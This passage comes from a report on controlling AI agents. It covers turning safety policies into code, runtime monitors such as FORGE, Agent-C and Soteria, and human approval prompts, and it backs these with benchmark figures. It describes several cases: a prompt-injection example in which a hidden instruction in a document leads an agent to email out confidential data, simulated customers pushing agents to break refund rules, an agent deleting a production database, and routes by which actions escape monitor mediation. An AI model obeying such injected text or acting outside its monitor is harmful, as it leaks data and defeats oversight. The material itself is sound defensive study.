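unless { context.approved };
```

Both versions stay close to the English sentence, and a careful reviewer would probably pass either. A few cases show where they go wrong.

| Action, with no approval on record | The rule's verdict | What the organisation wants |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the customer table in a database labelled "production" | Deny | Deny |
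| Delete the customer table in a live database nobody has labelled | Permit | Deny |
| Remove expired login sessions, as happens every night | Deny | Permit |
| Overwrite every customer record with blanks | Permit | Deny |

The rule allows the unlabelled database to be deleted because the sentence never defined "production". Datalog treats anything it can't derive from the recorded facts as false, so a database with no label is assumed not to be production. Replacing `Production(d)` with `not TestData(d)` would protect unlabelled data but cause some needless refusals. "Approved" is just as vague. Somebody who agreed last week to a general clean-up may or may not have approved this deletion, and the rule doesn't specify who can approve, what the approval covers or when it lapses.

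Rule writers can easily mishandle a missing fact. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) includes a set of Cedar rules for an agent that works with medical records. Two of the rules check the same item, which records whether the user has confirmed a change. If the item is false, both rules block the change. If it is missing, one rule still blocks the change and the other does nothing. Because one blocking rule is enough to stop an action, the change is still blocked, but only as long as nobody removes the stricter rule.

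The nightly clean-up needs an exception that nobody thought to write because a human reader would have assumed it. Mondl and colleagues had the same problem. Their source policy lets the agent mark an order as urgent only if the user has said that it is. An early version of the Cedar rule blocked every urgent order, including those the user had asked for, so they replaced it with one that relies on a search of the user's messages for expressions such as "rush", "right away" and "asap". This leaves a small gap, because a doctor who conveys urgency in words outside the list still won't get the exception.

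A rule against deleting records wouldn't stop an agent from doing as much damage by overwriting them, destroying the key to encrypted data, or shortening a retention period so that the database discards its contents. The programmer could add a rule for each of these but would never know whether the list was complete. A rule about effects, such as one that denies any action that would make production data unrecoverable, would cover them all. But to apply it, the checker would have to predict what each command will do, which makes the rule close to a standard again. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantees don't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

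### How much of a policy can become code

Some safety instructions are too vague for a programmer to encode. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely, looking for requirements specific enough that someone could tell from an agent's actions whether it had complied. They found that 61% of the benchmarks gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only goals with the key word undefined, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe". Only seven stated plausibly checkable requirements. Five of these had general rules for an agent with a narrow job, such as customer service, and the other two had rules that each applied to one task.

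Benchmark designers who leave the rules unstated still have to decide which behaviour counts as correct, and they don't always decide consistently. Hong and colleagues tried to infer the rules from the expected answers. In one benchmark for sales software, no single rule fits the expected answers to two tasks. The agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is worth pursuing in one task, but should answer a nearly identical question in the other.

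Where people had written specific requirements, most could be turned into code. Hong and colleagues went through three policies clause by clause and judged that ordinary program checks could enforce 74% of the requirements: 42 of 51 for customer service, 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car, and 34 of 57 for a medical-records agent. Of those enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple checks, such as whether the customer asking for a cancellation is the one named on the ticket.

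These three policies are among the easier ones, since two come from the few benchmarks that already had precise rules. The third is synthetic and was developed without input from any hospital. The medical benchmark, MedAgentBench, had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 50 requirements. An automated hazard analysis then produced 5,138 more, which they sampled and merged down to 38. They later set aside 31 of the resulting 88 as out of scope, for reasons such as the model having made up a requirement or the available tools making it impossible.

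The requirements that were hard to encode concerned the agent's tone, its duty not to make things up, the order in which it should go through a conversation, and common sense. One common-sense requirement is that the agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a substitute that a program can check, which is to block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is precise, but it would also refuse a customer who writes "I'd like my money back for the delay", so the organisation would gain certainty but widen the specification gap.

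### Machine translation of rules

Language models now do much of the translating, and an old result still shapes opinion about how well they do it. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, had models read descriptions of small planning problems, such as stacking blocks or moving balls between rooms, and write them in a formal planning language. GPT-4o's output was valid syntax 96.1% of the time, and a planner could find a solution 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% of the translations meant the same as the description. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained on the task, reached 34.2%. The range that Dantas and colleagues report comes from these two results. (They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims.)

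The figures describe models that are long out of date, and they don't cover safety rules. Zuo and colleagues also traced many of the errors to a simple mistake: models declared types for the objects, as other versions of these problems do, although the version being tested had no types.

Newer models have nearly solved this test. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 about 60 problems from the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 got the meaning right 93% of the time, or 98% after seeing one worked example, and Claude Opus 4.7 got every problem right. Both models could make up to two repairs after automatic checks, but they also scored above 90% on the first attempt.

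Problems that involve quantities and durations remain harder to assess. The two models reproduced the reference version exactly in only 7% to 25% of these cases. A translation can differ from the reference and still be right, so the true success rate is probably higher by an unknown amount. The result still matters because limits on agents, such as a maximum payout per hour, consist largely of quantities and durations. Rosa and colleagues also note that most of their descriptions were fairly formal and already close in structure to the code, which company policies seldom are.

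Two projects from 2026 translate actual policies. Mondl and colleagues fed the 88 synthetic medical requirements to a system in which Gemini 3 Pro writes Cedar rules. Software then checks the rules for errors, and a second model compares them with the original text. Mondl and colleagues report that their system covers substantially more of the requirements than the 23 that Hong and colleagues had coded by hand.

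Mondl and colleagues' main evidence is how often the Cedar rules would have blocked an agent in recorded runs. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of runs where the agent tried to change a medical record, but most of these runs were ordinary tasks with no attacker involved. Even after the hand-coded checks had removed every violation of the 23 requirements, the Cedar rules blocked 56% of all ordinary runs. The agents may have been breaking the other requirements that often, or the translated rules may be too strict. The block rate doesn't show which, and Mondl and colleagues chose to measure coverage rather than whether agents could still do their work. Some of the blocks also came from rules that Claude Opus 4.7 had copied from the program code of Hong and colleagues, so the block rate is a poor measure of how well the system translates English.

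The published Cedar rules differ from the policy because of choices a model or a programmer made while translating it. The policy tells the agent to retrieve only the information it needs, but the Cedar rule bans requests for more than 50 records at once. Mondl and colleagues justify the limit sensibly, since legitimate requests in their data were typically for ten or fewer. Still, the rule lets an agent fetch 50 records it doesn't need and stops one that needs 51 from getting them in a single request. The policy also tells the agent to confirm whether the user wants a new entry when it suspects a duplicate. The Cedar rule forbids duplicates outright, because the recorded runs contained no such confirmations.

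*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) keeps people more closely involved. A model drafts formal specifications from the policy document, and people then go through the document clause by clause, correcting the drafts and writing any that are missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. One formula allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after it has checked that reservation and found that the customer hasn't flown any part of it.

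He and colleagues report 100% conformance across 207 tasks and four models when a monitor blocks offending actions, meaning that no action broke the specifications as written. While auditing their results, they also found and fixed specifications that were wrongly encoded or missing. The careful clause-by-clause review had missed these errors, and people found them only by looking at what the agents had done. Still, it is encouraging that the work takes only a few hours, because an organisation could have two people do it separately.

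### What automatic checks on rules can establish

A computer can check a set of rules in several ways before any agent uses them, and the deletion rule illustrates the limits of each method.

A syntax check confirms that the rule is well formed, and a schema check confirms that it refers only to tools and fields that exist. The deletion rule passes both, but a rule with the wrong meaning would pass them too, as GPT-4o's scores of 96.1% and 24.8% showed.

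A contradiction check finds rules that can't be satisfied together. If one rule allowed deletion only with a manager's approval and another barred managers from approving deletions, the check would find the conflict. A related check finds vacuous rules, which have no effect, such as a rule whose condition can never be true. Both checks need only the rules, so they can be rigorous, but they can't detect that a live database has no label or that overwriting data is as bad as deleting it. The deletion rule would pass despite these problems because it is consistent.

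Coverage checks compare the rules with the policy document. He and colleagues, for example, confirmed that every clause about changing data had at least one matching formula, if a record of the agent's actions could show whether the agent had complied with that clause. This check catches clauses that nobody encoded, but it doesn't prove that the formulas are right, since a ban on fetching more than 50 records would count as covering "retrieve only what's needed". It also can't find clauses that are missing from the document itself. The policy "Do not delete production data without approval" has one clause and one rule, so its coverage is complete, but three of the four verdicts in the table are still wrong.

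A model can also read the rule next to the original sentence and judge whether they match. This is the only one of these checks that tests meaning directly, and its reliability depends on the model. Rosa and colleagues compared their own verdicts on 24 translations with those of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model. It agreed with them on 13, hardly better than chance. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. A current model would presumably do much better. But even a perfect judge would only confirm that the rule matches the sentence, and in the deletion example most of the problems are in the sentence itself.

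In 2024 a model might well have mistranslated a clear requirement into code. By late 2026 the translation is often good, at least for short and fairly formal text, and the larger risk is that the code accurately implements a requirement nobody had thought through. Test cases help more with this than further checks on the code do, because someone with authority over the policy can look at a case such as "overwrite every customer record with blanks" and say whether it should be allowed without knowing Cedar.

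### The rules that users write

Specialists write some policies, but many users of coding agents also write their own rules. Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. Users who tire of being asked can write an allow-rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which permits every command that starts with `python`. Both figures appear to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who had written an allow-rule had one that permits almost anything.

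The Python rule allows more than it appears to, because the `python` command runs any program it receives, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. A user who uses the rule to let the agent run tests without interruption has in effect given it access to the whole machine. The rule that let `ping` leak secrets had a similar fault, since both rules approve a command by name without limiting what it can do.

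The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had at least once either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic published these numbers to support a change to its product, and we can't tell from them what the users were thinking. Some surely knew they were accepting a risk in exchange for fewer interruptions, which may be reasonable on a machine with nothing valuable on it. Others probably believed they had allowed one harmless tool. Mondl and colleagues report similar pressure in their own field tests, where overly strict rules led developers to disable protection entirely. Claude Code now ignores the broadest allow-rules while a model is screening the agent's commands, and applies them again when the user switches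 to another mode.

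## Checking each action before it runs

Once people have put a rule into code, a program called a runtime monitor can check every action an agent proposes against that rule before the action takes effect. The fastest published monitors do this in less than a millisecond, so they easily keep up with agents. It is less certain that an agent will still finish its work after a monitor blocks one of its actions.

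### From proposal to verdict

Palumbo and colleagues, whose Datalog rules appeared in the previous section, built FORGE, a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file, and proposes an email to an outside recipient.

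FORGE holds the email back while it gathers facts about the action, such as the tool and the recipient, and about the person or account the agent is acting for, which it confirms from login credentials. It also gathers facts from the history of the session. FORGE keeps a graph that links each message or tool result to the earlier ones that may have influenced it, and it waits until the graph is up to date for this action. Without the history, it couldn't distinguish this email from a harmless one sent with the same tool.

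FORGE then evaluates the rules and blocks the action if any rule denies it, even if another allows it. If at least one rule allows the action and none denies it, the action runs. If no rule applies, FORGE uses the default the organisation has chosen. Here a rule denies any message to an outside recipient whose history includes both untrusted and sensitive material, so FORGE blocks the email. The agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

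A monitor can do more than allow or block an action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes rules with four possible responses: stop the agent, ask the user, make the model reconsider, or carry out a substitute action. When a vehicle is less than ten metres ahead, one of its rules for self-driving software changes the car's settings for following, yielding and overtaking.

With 32 agents working at once, FORGE's median delay was 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds from the agent's side. When Palumbo and colleagues replayed recorded requests, FORGE made about 24,000 decisions a second, some 1,500 times as many as Cursor's browser-building fleet would have needed. Wang and colleagues also report delays in milliseconds. A coding agent takes a step about every five seconds, so such a check adds almost no delay. Delays become noticeable only when a check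 requires a model to write more text, either to judge an action or to replace one.

### Harms that a monitor can stop

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes only the run so far and can do nothing except halt it. All of them are what computer scientists call safety properties, which have the form "this never happens". (The term is narrower than "safety" in ordinary use.)

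The reasoning is fairly simple. If a monitor halts a run that could still have turned out acceptable, it has stopped something the policy permits. It may therefore halt a run only when no continuation could be acceptable, and it can enforce a policy only if every forbidden run reaches such a point. Let *P* be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run, σ[..i] its first *i* actions, and τ any continuation. Then an enforceable policy must satisfy:

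σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an *i* such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every τ

"Never delete production data without approval" fits this form. Nothing the agent does after an unapproved deletion makes the run acceptable, and the monitor can halt the run just before the deletion. A cap on total spending fits too, if the monitor keeps a running total.

The rule "Pay every customer who is owed compensation" doesn't fit. The agent could always still pay at the next step, so the record so far never proves a violation. Requirements that something must eventually happen are called liveness properties. A deadline would create a definite moment of violation, but halting the agent then wouldn't get anyone paid. An agent that wrongly refuses compensation to the party of three in the airline example does this kind of harm by not paying what is owed.

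Designers can enforce more kinds of rules by giving a monitor more information or more power than Schneider assumed. One of He and colleagues' specifications requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, to confirm the result. Their system, Soteria, has the agent draft a plan before starting, then checks that every successful path through the plan includes the required follow-up. While the agent works, the monitor tests each call against the "never" rules, and when the task ends it checks for unmet duties. An agent can still depart from its plan, and the final check would then detect an omission too late to prevent it.

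A monitor also cannot determine whether a confidential file influenced an email, because that would require comparing the run with another in which the file had different contents, and the monitor has only one run. FORGE therefore enforces a stricter rule that can be checked from a single run. Because a language model reads everything in its session together, FORGE assumes that all of it may have influenced whatever the model writes next. This catches leaks, but it also blocks messages that the secret did not influence.

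### Blocking with simple rules

An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. In this format, the previous section's rule about production data would look roughly like this:

```
rule @protect_production
trigger DeleteData
check is_production
      !is_approved
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Each condition is a small program that returns true or false.

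Wang and colleagues tested such rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent refused many of them and tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these. Leaving out two categories in which the agent hadn't written the faulty code it was asked for, they flagged just over 90%. People inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. Because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risk categories they tested, the result shows that simple rules can catch known dangers but is weaker evidence about dangers nobody has listed.

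For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell modestly, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Simple rules work less well for policies about the order of events or the contents of a database. He and colleagues tested agents under AgentSpec rules and found that between 46.5% and 93% of runs had no violations, depending on the model and the benchmark. Those figures include runs in which the agent failed at its task, and agents completed at most 56% of tasks without breaking the rules. He and colleagues developed a competing system, and may not have got the best results AgentSpec can produce.

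### Blocking on the history of data

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE's use of history on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Every configuration below also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a defence.

| Policy | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 14.1% | 83.7% |
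| Block important actions once the agent has read untrusted material | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Check whether the user asked for this effect and where the target came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Both policies stopped nearly all attacks, but the stricter one also blocked more than half of the agent's ordinary work. The other policy allowed much of that work by checking where particular details came from. For example, an agent that had read an untrusted web page could still send an email to an address the user supplied. Even so, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks under this policy than with no monitor. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a newer one might find more ways to finish tasks within the rules.

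A monitor can also help an agent complete its tasks. On τ²-Bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. The gains came mainly from tasks in which FORGE had blocked an action, where success rose by 31 percentage points for the airline and eight for the shop. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, did slightly worse on the airline tasks with the monitor than without it.

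This improvement makes sense because the benchmark scores a task by comparing the final database with the correct one, and an agent that cancels the wrong booking often can't restore it. If a monitor blocks the cancellation, the agent gets another chance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports the same effect from short Python checks on an agent's tool calls and the database. The checks raised task success by blocking changes that would have made the task impossible to complete.

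### Generating a permitted action instead

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Agent-C that makes the model choose again when it proposes a forbidden action. Its rules can refer to the sequence of events. For example, one rule allows an agent to look up an order only if it has already successfully identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer.

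When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the record of the run and passes the record and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. The solver checks whether the run could still end with every rule satisfied. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call without running it and has the model generate another.

When a model's internal probabilities are available, Agent-C can go back to the part of the call that went wrong and make the model less likely to repeat that choice. With commercial models such as GPT-5, it has to have the model generate the whole call again. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the session and nothing else happens.

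GPT-5's conformance, the share of tasks without a violation, rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Kamath and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent also obeyed the rules, so some of the gain in success may come from tasks that GPT-5 had completed by breaking a rule. On ordinary tasks alone, success rose from 71.0% to 73.6% for the shop and from 38.0% to 42.8% for the airline.

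The effect was larger when simulated customers tried to get the agent to break the rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29% of the shop's hostile tasks, compared with none when Agent-C was used. In one task, a customer demanded a refund to a different account from the one used to pay. Claude had the policy in its instructions and still tried to make the refund. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

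Generating replacements takes time. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without it. Agent-C also did not always outperform simpler rules. The same model completed 35.8% of the airline tasks without breaking the rules under Agent-C and 38.7% under AgentSpec, although AgentSpec let violations through in about a fifth of the tasks.

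Soteria takes guidance further. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can go back to its plan and look for another way to do the task. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of airline tasks within the rules under Soteria, compared with 52% alone, though the cost per task rose from about $0.32 to $0.80.

He and colleagues also measured the monitor's own contribution. With a plan but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the airline tasks, but only 38% without a violation. With the monitor added, it still completed 62%, all of them without a violation. On a set of long office and file-handling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% with no monitor, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, the total fell to 18.6%, but all of those tasks were completed without a violation.

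### The verifier tax

The most pessimistic result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2,970 simulated customer-service sessions on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some sessions the agent acted without checks. In others, the same model also approved or rejected each proposed action, and the agent had up to three attempts to produce an acceptable one. The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without violations. With checking, the models also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, an increase that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

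The agents did just as badly without a checker, so blocking doesn't explain their poor results. They completed 0% to 2.6% of tasks safely and correctly without a checker and 0% to 5.3% with one. The total number of completed tasks barely changed either. When these agents completed a task, they had usually broken a rule along the way, often by relying on details they hadn't properly obtained. After the checker rejected an action, they seldom found a permitted way to finish.

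The 94% figure applies to one model in one domain, and Sah and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of actions and in another as a share of sessions. It is also hard to reconcile with their finding that about 94% of the same model's sessions in that domain contained one particular kind of violation. The most likely explanation is that the checker, a small language model that reads the policy as text, rarely recognised this kind. Sah and colleagues recommend an exact program check for it.

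Agent-C's results on the same benchmark look very different. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule, and includes Soteria for comparison.

| Study | Model and domain | No check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0% | 0.6% |
| Sah and colleagues | GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, shop | 11.3% | 42.1% |
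| Kamath and colleagues | GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52% | 88% |

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models Sah and colleagues used. The retries that Agent-C allows can't be the whole explanation either, because Sah and colleagues' agents could also try again. When Kamath and colleagues turned off the backtracking and had Qwen3-8B start each rejected call afresh, it still completed 36.5% of the shop's tasks within the rules.

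The quality of the check probably matters more. Agent-C compares each call with exact rules and with the database, so it catches every violation its rules describe and never rejects an action they permit. A small language model misses some violations and rejects some permitted actions, and an agent can learn little from a mistaken rejection. Kamath and colleagues also tested a small language model that read the policy and rejected calls it judged forbidden. With this checker, Qwen3-8B completed 7.2% of the shop's tasks within the rules, down from 11.3% with no check, under the same simulated customer and scoring. That 11.3% is several times what either of Sah and colleagues' models achieved unchecked, and Kamath and colleagues also used a much stronger model to play the customer.

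Scoring also accounts for some of the difference. Kamath and colleagues measured conformance against the same policies that Agent-C enforces, so the design should produce a score of 100%, and anything less would point to a bug. Sah and colleagues used a separate program that looked for violations their checker often missed. Exact rules had a smaller advantage in He and colleagues' tests, where agents completed 2 to 10 percentage points more airline tasks within the rules under AgentSpec than under a language model acting as judge. Neither team tested the models that Sah and colleagues used, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. The evidence so far ties the verifier tax to weak agents with an unreliable checker, and it would be a mistake to assume that every monitor imposes the same tax.

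### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and graded the evidence for their nine main claims using GRADE, a scheme that medical researchers developed for judging clinical evidence. They gave seven of the claims the lowest rating, "very low" certainty, which they take to mean that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

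The reviewers call the relationship between blocking actions and completing tasks safely the most consequential finding in the studies they covered, but note that it comes only from Sah and colleagues' study and needs independent replication. They rated the risk of bias as low in six studies, moderate in 14 and high in 12. The other six made no claim that could be tested in this way. AgentSpec and the verifier tax study were both rated moderate.

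The review has its own weaknesses. One person screened the studies, although three of its authors later repeated the screening and largely agreed, and its main search ended in May 2026, before *Reason Less, Verify More* appeared. The low ratings still seem right for the numbers in this section, because most come from two simulated businesses and they can change noticeably between runs of the same system. He and colleagues ran Soteria five times on the airline tasks with fewer planning attempts, and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 50.8% success with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, a difference too small to be sure of.

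The ratings matter less for the claim that a monitor can enforce a rule, because people can prove that mathematically from how the monitor works. Kamath and colleagues, for example, proved that if a run has followed the rules so far and Agent-C releases another tool call, the run still follows the rules. It is still uncertain how much useful work agents will get done under such rules, and how much harm the rules will prevent outside a benchmark.

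### What a monitor guarantees

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the rules deny will never run, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the facts the monitor receives are accurate. This means that actions will conform to the written policy, given the state of the world as the monitor has recorded it.

Security engineers call the first condition complete mediation, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists it among the field's established principles. It is hard to meet when an agent can run arbitrary programs, because a program may open a network connection by a route the monitor doesn't cover. FORGE's guarantees don't cover such routes. FORGE also didn't check the agents' final written answers in the AgentDojo tests, and the few attacks that still succeeded did so in those answers.

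It is harder to ensure that a monitor has accurate facts when many agents work at once. Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the database while it checks an action. If two agents handle separate messages about the same order, each agent's monitor may find no earlier refund and allow the payment. The customer then receives two refunds, although both checks were correct when they ran. Database engineers prevent this by combining the check and the payment into one step that nothing can interrupt, but a monitor outside the payment tool can't do that alone.

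Even if both conditions hold, the monitor will enforce any mistakes in the policy. Wang and colleagues' household robot may pour water only onto objects listed as safe to get wet. If the list omitted the kitchen sink, the robot could never empty a mug into it, and its conformance would still be 100%. Mistakes that allow too much are more dangerous. A monitor enforcing Railway's written policy would have approved the deletion of PocketOS's database.

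## Asking a person to approve actions

Unlike a monitor, a person who saw the command to delete PocketOS's database might have refused it. Approval prompts are attractive mainly because a reviewer can apply the required policy directly, including its unwritten parts, and so can stop an action that a faulty rule permits. But one person can review only a small share of what a busy agent does, and in one large test the reviewers stopped fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands they saw.

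### How many prompts one person can answer

The software that runs an agent can pause before an action and show it to the user, who allows or refuses it. Some tools also let the user allow similar actions for the rest of the session. After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, points out that this is often useful but can feel like overreach if the user objected to the aim and not just the command.

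If each decision takes 30 seconds, enough time to read a short command and think about what it will do, one person can make 120 decisions an hour.

| Who acts | Actions an hour | Reviewers needed at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| One coding agent, one action every 5 seconds | 720 | 6 |
| The Cursor browser fleet, 16 a second | 57,600 | 480 |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent, about 1,280 a second | 4.6 million | 38,000 |

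The last row comes from Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who counted 775 million tool calls in a sample of Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. Those sessions belonged to 3.2 million users, so reviewing their own agent's actions would take each user about two hours a week on average. But in the logs described earlier, 1% of requests needed 113 or more tool calls, and approving 113 calls would take nearly an hour.

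An agent that waits for approval of each action also loses most of its speed. If each action takes five seconds and each review adds 30, the agent completes about 100 actions an hour instead of 720. Zhu and colleagues found that about 61% of tool calls finished in less than a second, so a 30-second review would usually take more than 30 times as long as the action.

People can answer faster than this: the participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, or about 450 decisions an hour. Even they would fall behind a single coding agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists this kind of saturation among the ways human oversight can fail. One response is to keep agents' runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a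 survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct test of how well approval prompts work. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

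The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, which screens commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other two figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
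|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the 89% that the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to insert the command, so differences between testers may account for some of the drop.

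Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to justify making the classifier its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a live database would be. But people also tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. To choose fairly between people and a classifier, we also need to know how often each blocks harmless work.

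Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### What the reviewer sees

The testers' low score may be due as much to the prompts as to the testers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) illustrates the problem with `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, though the user can't tell what it does without opening the script. In that paper's 290 reports of agents damaging files, problems with user review contributed to 105. In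 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

Yan's participants saw plain descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount involved. Those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the assigned task and allowed 94.1% of the ones the task required. That is far better than the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. Clear wording is one likely reason. Another is that seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task, so participants had something to refuse every few prompts. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could contain more than 50 harmless ones, which is closer to real use.

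Another group in the same study wrote their own rules before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. It's understandable to choose "ask" rather than define a risk in advance, but this only postpones the decision. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed everything. The two groups didn't see quite the same prompts, so the rules may not have caused the difference. Both groups reported feeling equally in control.

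### Commands and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were acceptable. The testers approved 86% of the commands they clearly should have rejected, which is better evidence of inattention.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans, and it may well be right. A plan describes what the agent will try to achieve, which the user knows best, while judging a command often takes technical knowledge. Plans also come up less often and contain more information.

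There are other explanations, though. People often reject a plan just to ask for changes, even if they don't think it is dangerous. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. People who ask for a plan presumably want to discuss it, whereas permission prompts interrupt people who want to get on with their work. Rejection rates therefore can't show how accurately people judge plans or commands. Measuring that would require planting bad plans, as the vendor planted bad commands.

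Developers' accounts suggest that judging the direction of the work is a better use of their time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51% that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Experienced users also seem to move from approving each action to watching and interrupting. Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%.

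However, an agent may not follow the plan a person approved. PocketOS's user could have approved a sensible plan before the agent decided to delete the database. Plan approval would be safer if a monitor then blocked any departure from the plan and referred it to the user.

### Reviewers who tire

If people become less careful with each prompt, sending them more actions could let more danger through. Turan explored this with a simulation. A language model scored 125 actions for risk, and the system sent those above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depended on *n*, the number of reviews so far, and on a capacity *C*:

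r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

This reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance reaches 20% at the 65th review, and from then on the reviewer misses four in five dangerous actions.

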